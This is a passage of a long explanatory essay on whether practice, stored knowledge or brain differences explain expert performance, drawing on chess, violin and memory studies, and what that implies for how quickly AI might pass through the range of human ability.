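# Practice, knowledge or brain differences: what separates experts from novices, and what it implies for the pace of AI

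## What is in dispute, and why do AI forecasters care?

Expertise is reliably superior performance in a field such as chess, surgery or physics. Experts outperform novices by wide margins, though their brains have nearly the same design as everyone else's. Psychologists, geneticists and neuroscientists disagree about what causes the gap. AI forecasters have taken up the question too, because the answer bears on how long AI systems will take to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans.

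Chess shows the gap between novices and experts clearly, because every tournament player has an Elo rating, a number that measures playing strength. Beginners are rated around 800, according to *The range of human intelligence*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion and still the top-rated player, was rated 2804 in December 2026 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026).

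Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw a half) is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. A beginner who trails by 2,000 points can expect about one point from a hundred thousand games. The formula is only a rough guide when the gap is that large, but in practice the beginner loses every time.

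There are three competing explanations for this gap. The first is practice, the idea that strong players have put in thousands of hours and that a beginner who did the same would become roughly as good. The second is knowledge, meaning the facts, patterns and procedures a player has stored in memory. People often gain knowledge through practice, but they also get it from books and teachers, and some hours of practice add very little. The third is hardware, meaning physical differences between brains, such as size, wiring and faults, that don't come from learning.

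Practice, knowledge and brain differences overlap as explanations of expertise. Practice builds knowledge, and a person whose brain makes learning easy will gain more knowledge from the same hours of practice. So a claim like "expertise is 60% practice" may not have a definite meaning until someone says what they measured and in whom.

### The gap and the spread

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions. The first is what produces the novice-expert gap, the difference in average performance between beginners and experts. The second is what produces the spread among experts, or why some professionals are better than others. The answers can be completely different, for reasons that take a little statistics to explain.

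The usual unit of spread is the standard deviation, or SD. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, converts SDs into ranks for a profession of 2 million people. One SD above the median is about 300,000th place, two is about 50,000th, three is 2,700th, four is 63rd, and five is just beyond the best person in the field.

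Variance is the square of the SD. Unlike SDs, variances add up when the causes are independent of each other. Variance explained is the share of a group's variance that is associated with some factor. For a single factor, it equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 between hours and skill means that hours "explain" 25% of the variance. "Explain" does not imply causation here, since the association might run the other way (people who win a lot may practise more because they enjoy it).

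In an invented field, a person's skill equals their talent plus 0.5 points for every thousand hours of practice. Talent has an average of zero and an SD of 1 point. Experts average 10,000 hours of practice, with an SD of 1,000 hours, and are no more talented than anyone else.

A beginner of average talent has a skill of 0. The average expert has 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The gap is 5 points, and all of it comes from practice.

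Among the experts, practice explains only 20% of the variance in skill. Their hours have an SD of one thousand, which is worth 0.5 points of skill, so practice contributes a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. Talent contributes 1² = 1, which makes the total 1.25, and 0.25/1.25 is 20%. A researcher who studied only these experts would find a correlation of about 0.45 between practice and skill, and might conclude that talent matters four times as much as practice. That is true of the variance among experts, but it has nothing to do with why experts beat beginners.

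The percentage also moves around when the effect of an hour of practice stays exactly the same:

| Version of the example | Gap from the average beginner | Practice's share of the variance among experts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 points, all from practice | 20% |
| Every expert has exactly 10,000 hours | 5 points, all from practice | 0% |
| Experts' hours have an SD of 4,000 | 5 points, all from practice | 80% |
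| The field admits only the talented: experts average 2 points of talent, with an SD of 0.5 | 7 points, 5 of them from practice | 50% |

In the last row, talent does more to separate experts from beginners than it did in the original version, yet it explains less of the spread among experts, because people without it never got into the field. Mixing the groups changes the figure again, with practice explaining about 86% of the variance in a sample that is half beginners and half experts from the original version. Variance explained should therefore be reported with the group it was measured in, and a figure from professionals cannot be used for the general public.

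The example assumes that practice and talent simply add. Suppose instead that talent sets the learning rate, the improvement a person makes per unit of practice. One player gains 0.4 points per thousand hours and another gains 0.6. If they start level, they are 2 points apart after 10,000 hours each. The gap depends on both the hours and the difference in rates, so there is no correct way to divide it between practice and talent. This is why Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, distinguishes how fast people learn from how competent they have become.

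People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and what the scores have in common is called general ability, often written g. IQ tests estimate it on a scale with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ of 130 is two SDs above average. Like the SD, IQ places a person relative to other people. It has no natural zero, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. The scale also doesn't measure how far people are from a mouse, which is the distance at issue in the argument about AI.

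### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range (from the performance of an untrained person to that of the best in the world) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, since other humans are the only minds people deal with socially. On the scale Yudkowsky prefers, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the scale continues far to the right.

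Yudkowsky puts the two men so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks", but the two men's brain designs are much closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the chart into a forecast in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015). Bostrom expects AI to take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp, and more again to reach the village idiot. He then expects it to continue past human level without stopping, passing the theoretical physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

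If that is right, AI will spend hardly any time at roughly the level of ordinary people. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, illustrates the idea with an AI that might match an average person on January 1st, 2040 and Einstein on January 2nd. Nobody would have time to study the intermediate systems or write rules for them. In an excerpt published by CSER, a research centre on existential risk, Bostrom fears that somebody will work out how to build a superintelligent machine before anybody has worked out how to make one safe, which is more likely if AI passes through the human range quickly.

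Forecasters also use the range of human ability to measure how far AI might exceed it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. An essay from Redwood Research does a similar calculation in standard deviations (SDs). Say the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 SDs above the median of a broader field of 2 million, and the company's few best researchers are 4.5 SDs above it, a gap of 3 SDs. If AI took two years to cross that gap, and automated research then produced five years of progress in one year, AI would end that year ahead of the best researchers by 2.5 times the gap. The essay acknowledges that this may be a poor measure, since AI systems have a different pattern of strengths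 and weaknesses from people.

### What does the line measure?

The chart drew objections from the start. Yudkowsky recalls showing it at a 2006 conference, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, and suspected that reading science fiction about planet-sized brains helps people see the larger scale. This is a weak answer, because although vast minds may well be possible, that does not settle how far apart two humans are.

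Anna Salamon made the objection more precise in the comments on the essay at the blog Overcoming Bias. The line has no label, and it could represent at least two things. One is how much design effort it takes to build a given mind. By that measure, the distance from chimp to human is much larger than any distance between humans, because evolution took so much longer to cover it. Another is what the mind can accomplish. If that were measured by technological inventions, for example, it is far from obvious that the village idiot would belong nearer to Einstein than to the chimp.

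Yudkowsky granted the distinction but doubted that the two scales diverge as much as the critics thought. He said he was interested in what generates accomplishments, and gave the example of two clones of Einstein who have the same education up to the age of 23. One then does physics while the other is locked in an asylum, so their accomplishments differ enormously even though their brains are nearly the same. He also imagined a virus that kills enough high-IQ people to shift the whole population's IQ down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who in our world manage a McDonald's. Teachers would have recognized them as bright from early childhood and educated them accordingly.

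These are thought experiments, and the second leaves open how good the new physicists would be. Both assume that people with similar brains can end up with hugely different abilities or achievements because of what later happens to them. This protects the claim that people's brains differ little by conceding that their performance can differ greatly. Another commenter on the essay went further, arguing that reasoning skills that a culture has built up over centuries can, once a person masters them, produce differences much larger than the underlying differences in g.

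### Grace's reply

In the AI Impacts essay, Katja Grace uses the same two scales but calls them "performance" and "development effort". She first argues that measured performance varies widely, even among people already good enough to work in a laboratory or enter a mathematics competition. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top scientists in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Grace concedes that such figures do not separate underlying ability from learning or from non-cognitive skills.

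The second point matters more for forecasting. Grace argues that even if the human range is wide and brains are nearly alike, very little follows about AI, because people would differ noticeably however hard intelligence is to build. For instance, harmful mutations appear in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse. This doesn't show that the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, and the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners take. Her most extreme case is a brain-dead patient, whose brain may have much the same architecture as a healthy one. It would be absurd to infer that an AI at the level of the dead brain is a few tweaks away from the level of the living one.

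This seriously weakens the argument from anatomy, but it does not show that the crossing will be slow, and Grace does not claim that it does. Her separate evidence for slowness comes from game-playing programs, which took roughly forty years to get from 1300 to 2800 Elo at chess. Progress in more recent cases has been much faster. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, says that OpenAI's models went from grade-school arithmetic to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in three years.

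Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex found Grace's data convincing but her explanation incomplete. Mutations might account for variation between people, but he still could not see why that variation should look large next to the distance from a mouse to an average person. He considered several answers. One compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer whose owner can only run Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework. Evolution shaped the brain for things other than chess, so a novice plays through a slow, clumsy emulation, while a strong player has found a way to use much more of the brain's power. On this account, a beginner and a master could have equally good brains. Alexander himself objected that driving ought to suit the brain's native abilities, yet human drivers still vary a great deal.

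Another of Alexander's answers is that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Everyone is still smarter than a chimp, but most of the scale lies between humans, and AI that improves at a steady rate would spend most of its history there. Alexander thought this fitted the data well and found it shocking. But evolution covered the distance from chimp-like ancestors to humans quickly, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists, and that makes this answer less comforting.

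Choosing between these pictures requires facts about people that the charts leave out, and AI Impacts gives some examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new architectural features in the brain, then useful architectural improvements are probably not hard to find. If spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, then scaling up a machine should improve it a lot. It also matters how much of the difference between people is learned. Yudkowsky infers from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the range from village idiot to Einstein quickly. This inference works best if the difference between the two is mostly a matter of hardware. If most of it is learned, their similar brains show only that they started from nearly the same place, and the time an AI needs will depend on how fast it can learn what the expert spent years acquiring.

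## How much of the gap does practice explain?

Psychologists who attribute expertise to practice rather than talent usually cite a study of thirty violin students in West Berlin. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that much of what looks like talent is the product of at least ten years of intense training. They made exceptions for height and body size in some sports, and thought that inherited temperament might affect how much people practise, but otherwise saw no important role for innate ability.

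Ericsson and colleagues' argument is about deliberate practice, which is structured activity designed to improve performance, usually set by a teacher and done with feedback. With ordinary experience, by contrast, people tend to settle at a level that is good enough for the job. They cite typesetters with about ten years in the trade who still improved their performance by 58% to 97% over twenty weeks once they were paid a bonus for improving.

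### The violin students

Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin nominated students who might have careers as international soloists, and ten of them formed the "best" group. Ten "good" students came from the same department. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly produced teachers. Students in the three groups were of similar ages and had all started the violin at about eight. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since then, and kept a diary for a week. They also rated how much each of 22 activities improves violin playing, and 27 of the 30 gave practising alone their highest rating.

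By age 20, the best violinists had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the future teachers for about 4,600. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that skill corresponded completely to accumulated practice. They also argued that someone who had fallen behind could never catch up with rivals who started earlier and kept practising as much as they could.

Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* turned this into the "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson rejected. Ericsson and Harwell write in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) that there was never any evidence for a magic number, and that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

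All thirty students in the study had played for at least ten years, so it compares experts with better experts. Its results therefore bear on differences among experts rather than the gap between experts and novices. Nobody assigned the students' practice hours, so success may have led to more practice as well as the other way round.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study in Cleveland with 13 students in each group and registered their analysis in advance. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. The Berlin researchers had described the purpose to their students just before the interview. The table gives the average hours of solitary practice by age 18.

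| Group | Ericsson and colleagues, West Berlin | Macnamara and Maitra, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished students. Macnamara and Maitra estimated that practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin.

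These two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from pooling the best and good violinists and comparing them with the rest. The Cleveland figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 44%. The Cleveland students may also have been better players, since they had successfully entered 8.4 competitions on average, compared with 1.2 in Berlin. If hours matter less near the top, the link between practice and skill would be weaker in a group of better players.

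The claim about catching up has weaker support. One of the best violinists in Cleveland had practised only 3,978 hours by age 18, less than the average for the least accomplished group.

### What counts as practice

Violinists are one small case. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) searched through more than 9,000 papers for studies that had measured both accumulated practice and performance, and found 88, with 11,135 participants. The average correlation was 0.35, so practice explained 12% of the variance. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. (Later papers cite the same meta-analysis for slightly different figures, 14% overall and 23% for music.)

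These averages depend a lot on the task and on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 24% of the variance in predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. It explained 20% when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, and 5% when people or computers logged the practice as it happened. Perhaps successful people remember practising more than they did, although the logs probably also covered shorter periods.

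The share explained by practice was also higher when performance was measured by group, such as amateur or professional (26%), than when it was measured by standardised scores such as chess ratings (8%). Comparing amateurs with professionals includes some of the novice-expert gap.

The figure for professions rests on seven correlations from 321 people, who had presumably all done the basic training for their jobs already. Practice can explain almost none of the variance among professionals and still be the reason they can do the job at all, as in the invented field where every expert has exactly 10,000 hours.

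Ericsson and Harwell object that most of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice. Some counted the hours nursing students spent at lectures. In one study of athletes, the total included both time spent watching their sport on television and time in individual sessions with a coach. State-level athletes had spent nearly twice as long watching as international athletes, but the international athletes had spent eight times as long in the individual sessions, and the combined total hides this difference.

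Ericsson and Harwell therefore kept a result only if people could reproduce the performance reliably, if the practice aimed to improve that same performance, and if the practice hours were spent alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 of the 157 correlations met all three conditions, and none of them came from the professions. The average correlation rose to 0.54, which means practice accounted for 29% of the variance in performance.

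The share barely changed in games, going from 26% to 25%. It rose from 21% to 50% in music and from 18% to 34% in sports, but the new figures rest on only three correlations for music and five for sports. Much of the rest of the overall increase came from dropping nearly all the education studies, which had supplied half of the participants in the original meta-analysis and where the average share was very low.

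Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error. Random mistakes in remembered hours or performance scores weaken a correlation, so the standard correction divides the variance explained by the reliability of both measures, where 1 means no error. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

Practice would then explain 61% of the variance, but this figure is sensitive to the two assumed reliabilities. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 would give about 40%. Ericsson and Harwell chose 0.6 partly because people's estimates of their current practice had correlated at between 0.6 and 0.75 with their diaries. Memories of childhood practice may well be less reliable, which would push the corrected figure up. But the correction only deals with random errors. If the best performers exaggerate their past practice more than others do, the uncorrected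 figure is already too high. In both violin studies, students overestimated their current practice by about the same amount in every group, which is weak evidence against such a bias.

Together, the choice of definition and the correction raise the answer from 12% to 61%. The broad definition counts time spent on training of any kind, while the narrow one counts only time spent on the most effective training, which should predict performance better. But if researchers stop calling practice "deliberate" whenever it fails to predict performance, no result could count against the theory.

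Macnamara and Maitra give an example of the definition shifting. Ericsson co-wrote a study of Scrabble players that described the players' training as the best match for the theoretical description of deliberate practice. He later rejected the study because the training violated the original definition. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, ask whether the view is still testable.

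The requirement for a teacher seems to make little difference to the results. In Cleveland, teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance and all solitary practice explained 26%. Among the 14 correlations that Ericsson and Harwell kept, the average was 0.56 with a teacher and 0.51 without one, which is not a significant difference. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) disagree, arguing from data on 178 chess players that practice hours predict skill better when the practice is tailored to the individual.

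There is better evidence that the type of practice matters, regardless of who designs it. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, published in 2026, followed 44,213 Chess.com players using the site's activity records, so the data didn't depend on players' memories. The players spent more than 90% of their time on games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per unit of time. Players who choose to study may be more ambitious, so the figure might overstate what a casual player would gain by switching. But the result supports Ericsson's complaint that total hours of practice combine very different activities.

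### How many hours does a chess master need?

Guillermo Campitelli, who coached chess in Argentina before becoming a researcher, had noticed that many people reached much higher levels than he did with much less practice. He and Fernand Gobet surveyed Argentine players to investigate this. Every player who had become a master had practised for at least 3,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*.

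Above that minimum, the masters' total hours of deliberate practice varied widely, from just over 3,000 to more than 23,000. Ericsson and Harwell cite a range of 1,612 to 14,196 hours of solitary study alone to reach master level. By either measure, some players needed about eight or nine times as many hours as others.

Ericsson and Harwell think part of this is due to players whose commitment lapsed and who spent some years mostly playing socially. That seems likely, and some hours of study are surely better than others. But the survey's range also excludes players who studied for years and never became masters, because they have no "hours to master". The true variation in what people get from the same amount of work must therefore be larger than the range suggests.

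The minimum is just as informative. None of these masters got there on a few hundred hours, however gifted they were.

The Polgár sisters are another common example in this argument. László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that any healthy child could become a genius with the right upbringing, and he announced his plan to raise geniuses before he had children. He and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home, with chess as the main subject. Susan became a grandmaster and women's world champion. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, then the youngest ever, and later ranked in the world's top ten. Sofia became an international master, one title below grandmaster.

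Polgár's prediction came true three times, so luck alone is a poor explanation. The case shows that very early, intensive training can take children to a level that almost nobody reaches, and makes it hard to believe that only one child in a million has the necessary brain.

The Polgár experiment can't show that any healthy child would have done as well. The sisters shared their parents' genes as well as their lessons, and there was no comparison family. Nobody knows how many other parents have tried something similar and failed, because those families don't become famous. The sisters also reached different levels. Judit's best rating was more than 200 points above Sofia's, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of over 75%. This may reflect talent, hours of practice, or what each of them wanted to do with her life. But all three peaked above 2500, about 1,700 points above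 a typical beginner, so the differences between them are small compared with how much they all improved.

### Young stars and adult champions

If early training creates a lead that nobody can close, the best children should become the best adults. Güllich, Barth and colleagues tested this in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), using 19 datasets on 34,839 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. Two of Ericsson's critics, Hambrick and Macnamara, were co-authors.

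Güllich and colleagues found that top young performers and adult world-class performers are largely different people. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not competed at that level as juniors. Combining the two figures, they describe the groups as nearly 90% different. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults are also nearly 90% different.

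Early performance still matters, as a hypothetical group of 10,000 young athletes shows. Suppose 100 of them compete internationally as juniors, and 18 of those go on to do so as seniors. If those 18 make up 28% of the senior internationals, there are about 64 senior internationals, and 46 of them came from the other 9,900 athletes. Of the 146 athletes who competed internationally at either age, only 18, or 12%, did so at both. Yet a junior international had an 18% chance of reaching the senior level, compared with about half of one percent for everyone else, so the odds were nearly 50 times better. Güllich and colleagues report an odds ratio of 49 from real data, and say that this does not conflict with the small overlap between junior and senior internationals.

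One of their comparisons is less stark than it looks. The top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their thirties are 99% different people. But there are five times as many top earners as top children, so even if all of those children had become top earners, the groups would still have been 80% different.

Among adults at the very top, the better performers had often been worse when young. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three were 48 Elo points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at 14. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes and had spent more time on other sports. Nobel laureates had made slower early progress than nominees who never won.

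Macnamara, in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, takes the findings as the end of the 10,000-hour rule. The findings do count against the idea that a fixed number of hours leads to mastery. But many of the world-class performers had practised a great deal, and many were ahead of most other children their age, though behind some of the people they would later beat.

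### Can selection produce the reversal?

Michel Nivard objects that the negative correlation is a mechanical result of studying only the elite (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, a 2025 post on a Danish blog). *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint with simulations and data from chess and athletics, also concludes that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's correlation with success.

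To see how, suppose one die gives a child's early skill, another gives how much the child later improves, and their total is adult skill. The rolls are independent, so early skill and later improvement are uncorrelated in the whole population. But among adults who score 10 or more, anyone who started with a 4 must have improved by 6, while someone who started with a 6 needed to improve by only 4. In this elite, the correlation is therefore −0.5. A researcher who saw only these adults might conclude that early success holds people back.

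Even so, early skill still goes with adult skill. Elite adults who score 10 started at 5 on average, those who score 11 started at 5.5, and those who score 12 started at 6. The correlation has fallen from 0.71 to 0.5, but it has not changed sign. Güllich and colleagues are therefore right that a restricted range, on its own, would not explain their result. (As *Right-Tail Range Restriction* explains, the same shrinkage can hide a link between ability and skill in studies of experts.)

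A reversal can appear only if early results influence who ends up in the sample. Suppose the dice now stand for an athlete's junior and adult results, again unrelated, and everyone whose results add up to less than 9 quits before a researcher can find them. The remaining athletes with an adult result of 6 averaged 4.5 as juniors, and those with an adult result of 4 averaged 5.5. The better adults now seem to have been worse juniors, purely because of who quit.

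Something like this could easily happen in sport. A slow starter who would eventually have reached national level may give up at 17, while an early star, who has funding and an academy place, carries on. Early stars would then be overrepresented among national-class adults. Slow starters on their way to a world title improve so much that they stay in the sport.

The chess comparison is less open to this objection because the players qualified by their adult ranking alone, but it includes only 24 players. If their ratings at 14 had an SD of 150 points, a difference of 62 points would be about one standard error, and a difference that size often arises by chance. The comparison of athletes is much larger, with 508 world-class and 420 national-class competitors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its result and selective quitting is a more serious one.

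Nivard's objection goes too far if it means that studying an elite always reverses the correlation. But it is enough to show that the review doesn't justify the advice people might draw from it, that children should specialise later. To justify that advice, researchers would need to follow everyone who started, including those who quit.

### The gap and the spread again

The best evidence on the gap comes from watching the same people improve. Before the violin study, Ericsson and William Chase trained college students with average scores on ability tests to memorise material in the laboratory. After several hundred hours of practice, one student's memory performance had improved by more than 1,000%. A difference between brains at birth can't explain that gain, since it was the same student before and after. Together with the minimum of 3,000 hours among the Argentine masters, this is strong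 evidence that most of the gap between a beginner and an expert can't be closed without practice, but it doesn't show that practice would make everyone an expert.

However, additional hours of practice add less skill as they accumulate. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older ones had averaged 57,739 hours of solitary practice and the younger ones 17,927, yet the older pianists played no better. Much of their later practice went into maintaining what they could already do, and age may also have worked against them. Most of the improvement may come in the first few thousand hours, in which case total hours would be a poor guide to which of two experienced pianists is better.

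Practice explains around a quarter of the variance in performance in games, somewhat less or a good deal more in music depending on which studies are included, and almost none of the difference between the best and the good violinists in Cleveland. The unexplained variance reflects measurement error, the quality of practice and teaching, health, motivation and luck, as well as any effect of talent.

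Even the part of the gap that practice explains may partly reflect talent. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested in 1996 that people with more ability may practice more, because people give up things they do badly. Twin studies of music practice offer a way to test this.

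## What does an expert know that a novice does not?

Years of practice fill a chess master's memory with patterns, and many psychologists think these patterns are the main thing a beginner lacks. The idea goes back to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who compared how masters and weaker players choose their moves. He found that masters started with better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. The masters considered no more moves than the weaker players, and perhaps slightly fewer.

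De Groot found a large difference in memory between chess masters and weaker players. He showed them a position from an unfamiliar game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below master level did much worse.

### Real and shuffled positions

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a good club player) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Most of the positions came from games between strong players. The rest were real positions with the pieces moved to random squares. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one look.

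| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Shuffled middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

If the master simply had a better memory, he should have done better on the shuffled boards too. He also wasn't just remembering whole games he had studied. In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised the games that four of them came from, but his recall was almost the same for those four (83%) as for the other five (79%).

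Other fields show the same pattern. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a study in which the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 lines of a scrambled one. In another study, people learned both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones, and were then shown one arrangement of stones twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped so that nobody noticed. What they remembered depended on which game's patterns they were looking for. When they thought it was go, they remembered the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it was gomoku, the advantage reversed.

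Experts keep a small advantage on shuffled material, though textbooks often report that they lose all of it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used shuffled positions. The strongest group beat the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's, which had tested only three people, with two shuffled middle games each in the memory task. Most of the experiments were too small to detect the difference on their own. Players recall about one extra piece on shuffled positions for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions.

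This correction helps the theory, because a shuffled board will contain a few familiar pairs or trios of pieces by accident, and a player who knows more patterns should notice more of them. Gobet and Simon simulated this with a computer program, and its recall of shuffled positions improved slightly as it learned more patterns from real games, although nothing else about its memory changed. They also found no sign that masters were just guessing more often. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters later tested 36 players on positions randomised in several ways, and again found an effect of skill where a rival theory predicted none.

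### From a pattern to a move

Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember more because they see the board in chunks, familiar patterns that memory stores and recalls as one unit. A king that has castled behind three pawns and a knight, for example, is five separate pieces to a beginner but can be a single chunk to a master. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so a beginner can recall only a few pieces, while a master who remembers five chunks of four or five pieces each has recalled most of the board.

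Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ends and the next begins. Players usually placed several pieces in quick succession, then looked back at the original. Pieces placed after the same glance tended to defend each other, stand on adjacent squares or be of the same colour and type. Pieces placed just before and just after a glance were related in these ways about as often as chance would predict.

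In the memory task, pauses of more than two seconds divided the pieces in the same way, so Chase and Simon treated these pauses as chunk boundaries. The master's first chunk in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of the same colour.

The theory also explains how masters choose moves. A player looks at the board and recognises a pattern, usually without conscious effort. The pattern is linked in memory to things that tend to work in such positions, such as an attack on the king or a good square for a knight, so a promising move comes to mind. The player then imagines the position after that move. The patterns in this new position suggest the opponent's reply, and the search continues from there. A master can therefore find a better move than a club player without examining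 more moves.

Recall experiments test only the first of these steps, recognition. A 1958 study of gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, provides evidence that patterns become linked to moves. The psychologist E. H. Rayner watched people learn the game over five weeks. At first they worked out each line of play by analysis. Gradually they switched to looking for patterns for which they already knew a winning sequence. The most complicated sequence took 11 moves and began from a group of four stones that did not look threatening. Someone who knows that pattern only has to notice it, instead of calculating all 11 moves as a beginner would.

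### The student who remembered 80 digits

Chess masters have already practiced for years when psychologists study them, so it is hard to rule out that they had unusual memories from the beginning. Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon avoided this problem by training someone from scratch. Faloon, a co-author, was also the subject, called SF in the papers, and is the student whose memory performance rose by more than 1,000%.

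An experimenter read random digits to SF at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he didn't. His span rose from 7 digits, which is average, to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). The highest spans previously reported in the scientific literature were around 20.

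For the first four days SF did what most people do, repeating the digits to himself and setting one or two groups of three aside. He reached 8 or 9 digits, and on the fourth day he explained why he thought he could not improve further. The next day his span jumped by four standard deviations. SF was a keen long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times (Chase and Ericsson, 1980, *Skilled Memory*). The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 years, and 1943 became a date near the end of the Second World War.

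To check that his digit span depended on running times, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists in which no group of digits could be a time. He had not yet thought of using ages, and his span fell by about 20%. When every group could be a time, it rose by more than 25%.

SF also needed a way to keep the groups in order. Before each list, he planned how to divide it, putting three or four digits in a group, several groups in a larger group, and eventually those in still larger ones. Another student coded digits as dates and times of day but never developed such a structure, and her span stalled at about 18 digits, or four groups.

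His short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He never put more than four digits in a coded group, and if he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he lost only the last few digits, because the rest were already in long-term memory. When Chase and Ericsson tested him on random consonants instead of digits, his span was still about seven.

SF might have been unusual, so Chase and Ericsson recruited a second runner, DD, and taught him the system. Even though DD did not have to invent it, he reached only 68 digits after 286 sessions, while SF's best was 82 after 264. Somebody can explain the system in a few minutes, but using it at one digit per second takes hundreds of hours of practice. Both men kept improving long after their systems were essentially complete. Chase and Ericsson suspected that the men were getting faster at coding and retrieval, but had only a little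 data on this.

Other students might not have done as well. Both men were excellent runners who already knew a huge number of race times, and both were willing to keep coming back for two years or more. One unmotivated student never found a coding method and quit after a couple of weeks, having barely improved.

### Templates and long-term working memory

The digit experiment also pointed to a problem with the original account of chess memory. If masters keep their chunks in short-term memory, a distracting task should make them forget most of the board, but it has little effect. Masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, which should be far more than short-term memory can hold.

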